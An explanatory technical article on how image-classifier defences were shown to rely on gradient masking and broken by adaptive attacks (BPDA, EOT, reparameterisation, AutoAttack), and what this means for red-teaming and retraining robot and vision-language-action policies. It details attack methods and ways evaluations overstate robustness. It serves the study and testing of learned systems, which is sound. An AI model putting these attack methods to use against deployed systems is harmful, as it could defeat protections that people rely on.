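# Adaptive attacks and gradient masking: lessons from image classifiers for testing robot policies retrained on found failures

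## Searching for failures, retraining on them and searching again

Falsification means testing a control system by searching, usually in a simulator, for conditions under which it violates its specification. Developers of learned robot controllers often train the controller on the failures they find and then search again, hoping to find fewer. Researchers working on image classifiers went through the same cycle earlier, with small changes to images in place of physical conditions, and many of their apparent successes did not last. Some defences had only produced gradient masking, which made gradients useless to an attacker while the harmful images still existed. One kind of gradient masking is called obfuscated gradients. Researchers exposed such defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or re-optimised against the specific defence being tested.

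### Policies, scenarios and scores

A policy, written π, is the learned controller that turns a robot's observations into actions. For an arm with a camera, the policy takes in images and joint angles and outputs motor commands. Some current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large pretrained networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. A simulator is a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it move in response to the policy's commands. A rollout is one run of the policy, either in simulation or on a physical robot.

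A scenario, θ, is one setting of everything the tester may vary, such as the shape of an object, friction, a push or an error in a sensor. Θ is the set of scenarios the tester allows. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario with 25 numbers, which fix the positions of the objects, the pose of the camera, the position of the light and some colours.

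Rollouts in a scenario yield a score J(π, θ). Low is bad, and a value below a set threshold c counts as a failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as finding a disturbance that makes the system violate its specification, and call such a disturbance a counterexample. In symbols, the search looks for

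θ* = arg min J(π, θ) over all θ in Θ,

and it succeeds if J(π, θ*) < c.

A graded score helps the search more than a bare pass or fail. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet should keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the runway's centreline, and the score for that requirement is the smallest margin left during the run. A run that strays 1.4 m scores lower than one that strays 0.2 m, although both pass, so the search can move towards runs that are closer to failing.

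Researchers call such a score robustness. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods for lowering it. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next scenario. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts a sampling distribution towards low scores, and evolutionary algorithms mutate and recombine earlier scenarios. Searches also differ in their access to the policy. A white-box search has full access to the policy's internals, a black-box search has only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box search has something in between.

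### One round with a plug

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for failures of a policy that controls a robot arm inserting a USB plug into a socket, and then retrained the policy. Each scenario was a plug shape, represented as a mesh of triangles. The search could move some points of the mesh while others stayed fixed, as long as the result was still a plausible plug. They did not assume that the simulator supplied gradients, so the search sampled a population of deformed plugs, ran the frozen policy on each from random starting poses, kept the shapes with the lowest success rates, altered those at random and repeated the process.

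A policy that inserted the ordinary plug in 96% of simulated attempts succeeded in 25.0% with one of the resulting shapes and 45.0% with another. The weakness also appeared on a real arm, where the success rate fell from 90% with the ordinary plug to 22.5% and 55.0% with printed copies of the two shapes, each tested in 40 trials.

One copy of the policy was then retrained on the first shape and another on the second, each with the ordinary plug mixed in. Success on the bad shapes rose to 87.8% and 93.8% in simulation, and to 90.0% and 82.5% on the real arm. Retraining on the first shape also reduced simulated success on the ordinary plug from 96% to 87.5%.

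Those gains come from a replay test, which runs the retrained policy, π′, on the failures already found for π. A fresh search instead minimises J(π′, θ) from the start. In the plug example, it looks for new shapes that the retrained arm cannot insert, which might well include a plug bent in another direction. A fresh search is also a held-out search if the search method, its settings or the family of scenarios played no part in retraining.

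To retrain a VLA model, Liao, Ren and colleagues' *VLAMotor* (2026) uses an agent built on a vision-language model to turn the VLA model's failed runs into successful ones, then trains the VLA model on the repaired runs. Zhao and colleagues instead use the policy's own successes. They run each scenario four times, save the shortest successful run wherever the policy fails sometimes but not always, and add 10% of the original training data. Liao and colleagues also point out that many failures stem from the same defect. A long list of counterexamples may therefore come from a single weakness, and fixing that weakness through retraining can clear the whole list.

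The TaxiNet study searched for failures in a retrained policy. The original network met a relaxed requirement (get near the centreline within ten seconds and stay there) in 55% of some 4,000 random runs. After retraining on a broad mix of conditions, it did so in 82%. Fremont and colleagues then ran a cross-entropy search against the retrained network. After about 1,200 runs, the search had placed roughly 79% of its probability on starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway, close to where another runway crosses. Such a result is easy to interpret because a counterexample proves that a failure exists, at least in the simulator. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, and the experience with classifiers shows why.

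### The same loop for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a classifier gets wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts attack and defence into one formula. Let L(w, x, y) be the loss of a classifier with weights w on image x with true label y. The loss grows as the classifier does worse. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, chosen from a permitted set S to make L(w, x + δ, y) as large as possible. Commonly, S lets each pixel value change by at most a small amount ε, called the perturbation bound.

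A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, whether the loss rises or falls when that value goes up a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this over and over:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xₜ, y)) ).

Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls the image back inside the permitted set around the original.

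A black-box attacker, who sees only inputs and outputs, can still estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time. However, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues count 120,001 queries for a single gradient of a 200 × 200 colour image (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

Adversarial training, the defence, looks for weights that do well against the worst permitted perturbation:

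min over w of E[ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training on whatever the attack finds. In practice PGD takes several steps against the current weights for each batch of images, and the weights then update on the altered batch. Ordinary networks drop to about zero accuracy under PGD. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried.

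The robot loop has much the same form as adversarial training, with the negative of J in place of the loss and Θ in place of the set S. But adversarial training attacks the current weights at every step, whereas Goel and colleagues searched against a frozen policy π and retrained afterwards. Their training set therefore held failures of π, which need not be the failures of the retrained policy π′.

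### When the second search finds nothing

Mądry and colleagues say that a trained classifier should ideally have no adversarial examples, and that failing this, they should at least be hard for an attacker to find. The difference matters when interpreting a test. If a fresh search uses up its budget against π′ without finding a score below c, there may be few failures left in Θ, or there may be many that the search can no longer find.

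Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the search's success rate cannot separate these cases. Take many different plugs as starting points. Let e be the share of them for which some allowed deformation makes the policy fail, and let d be the share of those cases in which the search finds such a deformation. The search then succeeds on a share

h = e · d

of all the plugs. Before retraining, let e be 80% and d 90%, so that h is 72%. After retraining, h is 8%. If d has stayed at 90%, then e has fallen to about 9% and the retraining worked. If e has stayed at 80%, then d has fallen to 10% and the policy is as fragile as it ever was. The tester observes h and neither of its factors.

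The policy's own success rate does not settle the matter. On replayed failures, it measures performance in scenarios that the policy has trained on. On randomly drawn scenarios, it is more informative because the drawing does not depend on a search that retraining might have misdirected, but it can easily miss a small region where the policy nearly always fails. It is also an average, and TaxiNet's 82% did not show that the remaining failures clustered around one crossing.

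*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much d can vary between tools. It describes a yearly competition between falsification programs, in which the systems are not retrained and only the tools differ. One task is to make a simulated car exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds, in ten trials of at most 1,500 simulations each. Random search and three of the tools failed in every trial. Two others succeeded in all ten, one of them after about 31 simulations on average. In a variant with a fixed input format, a tool that gets candidates from a language model succeeded on its first simulation in all ten trials. An engineer who had only one of the unsuccessful tools could have concluded, after thousands of simulations, that the car never goes that fast.

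On a steam-condenser task in the same competition, no tool with a reported result found a violation. One tool, Part-X, also estimates what share of inputs fails, and its 95% upper bound for the condenser was below 0.003%. For a task with five cars in a line, the printed upper bound was zero, although Part-X had found violations in nine out of ten trials. A good search can therefore find failures nearly every time even when only a tiny share of inputs fails.

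Retraining can lower d for a search that used to work. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss classifiers trained against the fast gradient sign method, which is roughly a single step of PGD. These classifiers resist the single-step attack very well but fail completely under PGD. If the developers had repeated only the attack they trained on, the model would have seemed robust.

The choice of score can hide failures too. Zhao and colleagues set a scenario's estimated failure rate to zero when all four rollouts fail, because there is then no successful run to train on. This makes sense for collecting training data, but it gives a scenario where the policy always fails the same score as one where it never fails. A tester who reused that score for the final check would miss the worst cases.

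Corso and colleagues say that when a black-box search finds no failure, further sampling increases confidence in the system. This holds only to the extent that the further samples had a fair chance of finding a failure. Mądry and colleagues tried to show that their samples did. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They concede that isolated perturbations with a much higher loss could still exist. Their result is evidence about d only for attacks that follow gradients.

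### Where robots differ from classifiers

A classifier maps one image to one label, but a robot acts in closed loop, where each action changes what the camera sees next. A small error may grow over a run, or the controller may correct it, so a wrong output from the neural network need not make the robot fail. Elimelech and colleagues therefore consider it inadequate to verify the network in isolation when the specification concerns the whole system.

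Robot scenarios are also mostly defined by physical conditions, even when the policy receives them as pixels. TaxiNet, for example, had trouble with the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues stress that such a case could easily arise in the real world, unlike an adversarial example made pixel by pixel. But no single number like ε bounds the set of scenarios. Testers choose which parameters make up Θ, so a search over plug shapes alone leaves friction untested.

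Many robot searches, including the one for plug shapes, use no gradients, so gradient masking in the strict sense cannot affect them. But they still depend on scores that fall as the search gets closer to a failure, and retraining can change those scores.

Finally, a robot policy may have no malicious attacker. A weakness that is hard to find gives a classifier's owner some reassurance, because an attacker has to work to find it. But if a worn mould turns out misshapen plugs that make the policy fail, the arm will meet them as often as the mould produces them, without anyone searching for the weakness. Retraining that makes such failures harder to find but no rarer hinders the tester without making the policy more reliable.

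## How classifier defences made gradient attacks fail

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted nine papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined all nine and found that seven depended on gradients that an attacker could not use. Its new attacks defeated six of those seven defences completely and the other partly.

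PGD needs a useful gradient at every step, so it stalls on a network that masks its gradients, and the developers record high accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and they describe three forms.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because some step of the computation is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, replaces each pixel value x, a number between 0 and 1, with a row of K ones and zeros:

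τₖ(x) = 1 if x > k/K, and 0 otherwise.

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes the code 1111110000, and so does 0.67. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. The designers therefore wrote a substitute attack for the discrete codes. Their network kept 50% accuracy under that attack on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of ε = 0.031 (about 8 of 255 brightness steps). CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

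Stochastic gradients come from defences that behave randomly. One of the nine defences rescaled each image to a random size and padded it randomly with zeros before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position is of little use for another. The designers' strongest attack optimised the image against a small, fixed set of random draws and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They dismissed an attack over many more draws as computationally impossible.

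Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so gradients can vanish or explode over a very long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to rewrite an image, piece by piece, into a similar but more probable one, which is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered it impractical to attack the defence by backpropagating through the whole computation.

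### Recovering a usable gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around components that have no useful derivative. Suppose the defended classifier computes f(g(x)), where g cleans the image and f classifies it. A cleaner should leave most images nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and its derivative is roughly that of a component that does nothing. At the current image a, the attacker can therefore use

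∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = a  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(a).

The attacker runs the image through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one. This gradient calculation treats the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. Other components need a different stand-in, which can be any smooth function that resembles them. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at k/K with a ramp, min(max(x − k/K, 0), 1). The attack uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. The real component runs on the forward pass, so the attack still measures the loss of the actual defence. For some defences, using the stand-in on both passes made the attack far weaker or useless.

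Against random defences the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence applies a transformation t drawn from a distribution T, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ to tₙ are n draws from T. The attack that the designers of random resizing had called impossible reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly switches off neurons, ten draws per step were enough.

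Reparameterisation avoids a long computation instead of differentiating through it. The attacker looks for a differentiable function r whose outputs the defence leaves alone, so that g(r(z)) = r(z), and then searches over z. Defense-GAN shows both the idea and its limits. It has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit, and it replaces each input with the closest picture that G can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched among those pictures directly, by minimising

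‖G(z) − x‖² + λ · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ falls as the classifier comes closer to an error and λ sets the balance. They found a misclassified picture close to every input they tried. A perfect Defense-GAN would leave these pictures unchanged and misclassify them all. The real one finds the closest picture only approximately and shifts them slightly, which was enough to spoil the attack. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy came from an imperfection in the defence's own optimiser, since the adversarial examples were there.

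The table gives the accuracies for all nine papers. Image sets and perturbation bounds differ between rows.

| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy in the re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, in part stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | The designers' own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
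| Random switching-off of neurons | Stochastic | Only a single-step attack | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Over 95% for the strongest model | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 16% | 15% |

The detector is unusual because its designers did try an adaptive attack. It scores an image by the distances to its nearest neighbours among other images, and their attack used gradient descent to try to lower that score. The score is differentiable, but its gradient is computed for the current neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of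 them as normal.

Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, with a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against the weak substitute attack, so its training had not included the perturbations that a better attack would find.

### Masking that comes from training alone

None of this requires an added component. In single-step adversarial training, the developer trains on x₁, the image after one gradient step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that the training loss can become small in two quite different ways. The network may become robust, so that

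L(w, x₁, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ≈ 0,

or its loss may become so curved near each image that a single step no longer leads anywhere harmful:

L(w, x₁, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y).

The training loss can be equally low for two different solutions. In the terms of the previous section, one lowers e, the share of cases that contain a failure, and the other lowers d, the share of those cases in which the attack finds one.

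Tramèr and colleagues found gradient masking in a version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that another group had trained against single-step attacks. A single-step attack raised the standard network's error rate to 69.6%, but raised the adversarially trained network's only to 26.6%, from 22.0% on unaltered images. Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, raised the adversarially trained network's error rate to 36.3%. When Tramèr and colleagues used half of the allowed perturbation for a random step and the other half for a gradient step, its error rate rose to 64.8%, because the random step had moved the image out of the small region where the gradient was misleading.

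The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the loss had not gone flat, but the gradients pointed in poor directions for the attack. Inception v4's error rate was also lower on perturbations computed on the trained network (31.1%) than on those computed on the ordinary one (39.2%). Training had made the attack produce weaker perturbations, beyond any resistance the network learned to the usual ones.

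Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that classifiers trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step attacks, which they called catastrophic overfitting. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. When the training attack started from the unaltered image, the network reached 85.18% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.00% under PGD. When it started from a random point within ε of that image, accuracy was 85.32% on ordinary images and 44.01% under PGD, about as good as the much slower training with PGD. But lengthening the step to 16/255 returned accuracy under PGD to zero.

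The suspected cause was a lack of variety in the training perturbations. A single step from the unaltered image changes each pixel value by −ε, 0 or +ε, while the perturbations that broke the collapsed network more often fell between those values. A different attack, five-step PGD, easily caught the collapse when run on one batch of training images after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Stopping training at the first sudden drop in accuracy under this attack left a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

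Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network went on resisting the training attack. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took about 75 batches. Accuracy on ordinary images rose during the collapse, so it gave no warning. Three-step PGD also missed the collapse, reporting that robust accuracy had risen to 86% on a network that failed against ten-step PGD. Wong and colleagues' quick check therefore works only if the checking attack is strong enough. The cause of the collapse is still disputed. Pan describes a drift of the weights in directions that hardly affect the training loss, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*,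 liken it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a network has learned to respond to.

Training against a multi-step attack makes gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, a popular training method that uses a multi-step attack and penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. They compared two runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, that differed only in their random seed. The first network scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. The second scored 28.7% and 10.4%, so anyone choosing by PGD accuracy would have picked the second network, whose gradients were masked. Masking appeared in seven of ten runs with those settings, but in none when the batches were twice as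 large.

Very little training can make a classifier resist standard gradient attacks without making it robust. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and adversarially trained only the small network, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around one millionth. The combined model was fully differentiable and had none of the usual components that break gradients. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier went from 0% to 88% accuracy under standard PGD. BPDA, which here meant ignoring the front network when computing the gradient, brought accuracy back to 0%. This should concern developers who adapt a large robot policy by training a small added part.

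Tramèr and colleagues trace the misleading solution to training the same weights that determine how strong the attack is. Robot retraining differs from these cases because a policy that trains on a fixed set of old failures cannot make the set any weaker. Tramèr and colleagues' remedy similarly took some of the adversarial images from other, fixed networks. This reduced the masking and made the classifier more robust to transferred attacks, but white-box iterative attacks still broke it.

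Cascade adversarial training, one of the two ICLR defences without masking, is even more similar to the robot loop. Its designers computed adversarial images on a first network and added them, along with single-step examples, to the training data of a second. The defence held up under re-examination, but with only 15% accuracy at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for adversarial training with PGD. Retraining once on a fixed set of failures thus seems less likely to mislead the next search, but it may also do little against new failures. The policy regains its influence over the search when the developer keeps searching and retraining, or trains several copies and keeps the one in which the search finds the fewest failures. That selection rule would have favoured the masked TRADES network.

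### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, each a result that a properly working attack should not produce.

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows more, so the gradients are probably misleading. Perturbations transferred from another network had reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, when its designers' white-box attack left 80%.
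3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a picture of a dog, so any failure lies with the attack. An unlimited attack on the strongest Defense-GAN model succeeded less than 5% of the time.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. This takes something like 100,000 random points within the permitted set.
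5. A larger perturbation bound does not bring more success. Every perturbation allowed under a small bound is also allowed under a larger one, so success should never fall and should normally climb.

Signs of gradient masking can also appear in classifiers that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined classifiers trained on voting data and found gradients of exactly zero in two of them, because the networks had become so confident that floating-point rounding erased the gradient. In another classifier, the attack's success did not rise steadily with the perturbation bound.

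Any one of the signs is good evidence that the attack is faulty, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that it works, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, many researchers were still treating the list as a sufficient test. Their counterexample was a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. It showed none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with ε = 2/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 65.44% without the noise and 70.26% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%, so the noise had made the network slightly less robust.

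The likely reason is that the noise weakened PGD without breaking it. A slightly weakened attack can still beat a single-step attack, random sampling and a black-box attack, and still improve with a larger bound. The signs appear when an attack does worse than one it should beat. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the test, but concede that some masking may still go undetected.

Randomness can also weaken the black-box attack that the second sign relies on. Boytsov and colleagues added their front networks to adversarially trained classifiers and had the system pick one of three at random for each query. One such system kept 92.4% accuracy under gradient attacks, and adding a black-box attack based on random search lowered this only to 90.8%. Accuracy fell to 18.2% under perturbations computed on the classifiers without their front networks.

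Gradient masking continued to mislead researchers well after the list appeared. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a defence that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Unbounded attacks on it produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which suggested that its gradients were sound. The defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but 11% under an attack built from existing techniques, including EOT and a simpler way of combining the network's layers. The defence's designer found a bug in the attackers' first version, which had allowed perturbations ten times too large. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found a similar problem in privacy research, where apparent protection against the reconstruction of training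 data can reflect a failed attack. Some defences do survive adaptive attacks. When *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct images, one collapsed but another lost only a little accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also used a test that comes closer to measuring d. The tester replaces the defended network's last layer and trains the new one so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then tests the rebuilt network with the attack from the defence's original evaluation. Because e is now 100%, the attack's success rate h equals d. The attack succeeded in only 60% of cases, so it was missing failures that were certain to exist. A high rate would have been less conclusive, since an attack may work on the rebuilt layer and still fail on the original one.

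## Adaptive attacks and the evaluation checklists

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one made after the defence is complete. The attacker knows how the defence works, exploits that knowledge and is limited only by the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. They compare a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. If the designers change the defence, an adaptive attack has to take account of the new version. By this definition, a search that worked well on the policy π is not yet adaptive for the retrained policy π′, because nobody has adjusted it to what retraining changed.

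Rerunning a standard attack is not enough to test a defence, because researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against earlier defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that these attacks may work badly or fail against a new defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states the problem as an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

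Almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got around every one using existing techniques. Almost all of the designers had tried an adaptive attack, but many had reused one adapted to an earlier defence.

### Two broken defences

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) changes what each layer of a network passes on. If v is the layer's output, the next layer receives

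φₖ(v)ⱼ = vⱼ if vⱼ is among the k largest entries of v, and 0 otherwise.

A tiny change to the image can alter which entries are among the k largest, so the network's output jumps. The designers wanted this effect because it makes gradients useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. For a black-box test, they used adversarial images computed on an independently trained copy. Such images often fail to transfer because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally.

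Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then plotted the network's output along a line leading away from an image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes only the stretch on which the image happens to lie. They therefore estimated the average gradient over a wider neighbourhood,

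g(x) ≈ (1/M) Σ ∇ₓ L(w, x + δⱼ, y),

from M = 20,000 random perturbations δⱼ with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps with this average, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% at this bound, so adding k-WTA had cancelled its benefit.

The second defence, ensemble diversity, contains nothing that should mask gradients. It combines several networks and adds terms to the training loss that reward them for ranking the wrong classes differently, in the hope that an image that fools one network will not fool the others. The designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the ensemble appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained model at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. The designers had run PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the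 bound. That is just enough to go straight from the original image to the edge of the permitted set, with no steps left to change direction.

| Attack on ensemble diversity | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' attack, ten steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
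| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

PGD had converged by 250 steps, but every image on which it failed still had an adversarial example. A different attack found these examples by starting from a misclassified image far from the original and moving towards the original along the boundary between correctly classified and misclassified images. Convergence therefore shows that more steps of the same attack will not help, but not that there are no adversarial examples left to find.

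An attack can also optimise the wrong quantity. Another of the thirteen defences added one detector per class to a classifier and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes, but that detector could belong to a different class from the one the classifier predicted. Tramèr and colleagues aimed the whole attack at one wrong class at a time and lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. A robot search also needs a consistent score J, which rules out any score that gives the same value to a scenario where the policy always fails and one where it never fails.

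### What the 2019 checklist is for

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from the errors that had misled earlier evaluations. They warn readers not to follow it blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest known defences don't pass them all.

**State the threat model.** Without a stated goal, knowledge and limits for the attacker, nobody can refute a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, apart from small secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as fresh random numbers. Their reasoning also covers systems without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have a chance of only

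1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

of revealing a failure. A search for the worst case may find one much sooner.

**Adapt the attack.** The attack should run against the entire defence, including any preprocessing or detector, with a loss that suits it. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because training has tuned the network against it. Several attacks help if they differ in kind, and the tester should combine their results image by image. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the classifier is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy to report for n images is

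(1/n) Σₓ minₐ s(a, x).

If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but this formula correctly gives zero.

To show that an attack has converged, the tester plots its success rate against the number of steps and checks that doubling the steps doesn't raise it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries. The tester should also run the attack from about ten random starting points.

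**The tester should also try attacks that don't use gradients.** Some use the classifier's confidence values and others only its final label. One of the five warning signs is that such an attack does better than a white-box attack, and Carlini and colleagues look for this on individual images as well as on average. The tester should examine any image on which only a gradient-free attack succeeds. In 2019 these attacks still did badly against randomised classifiers, so their failure was weak evidence that such a classifier was robust.

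One check is to raise the perturbation bound until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. One of the thirteen defences in the study by Tramèr and colleagues still had nearly 40% accuracy at that bound. Its designers had plotted accuracy against the bound, as recommended, seen it fall and concluded that their gradients were sound. But their code applied logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Fixing this and making a few further improvements to the attack reduced accuracy at a bound of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 5%.

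**Comparison with random noise.** Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image to check for another of the warning signs. Tramèr and colleagues found that random perturbations cut one digit classifier's accuracy to below 50% after a few thousand tries. The classifier was random and misread even unaltered digits 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker only had to keep submitting the same picture.

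### Making the checks routine

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package that aims to remove the evaluator's choices from the test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, and at set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss so far has stalled. After each halving, they resume from the image with the highest loss. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

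The two versions of PGD use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing a single decision. The other therefore uses a ratio in which the constant cancels:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

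Here zᵢ is the score for class i, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version and 41.16% under the ratio version.

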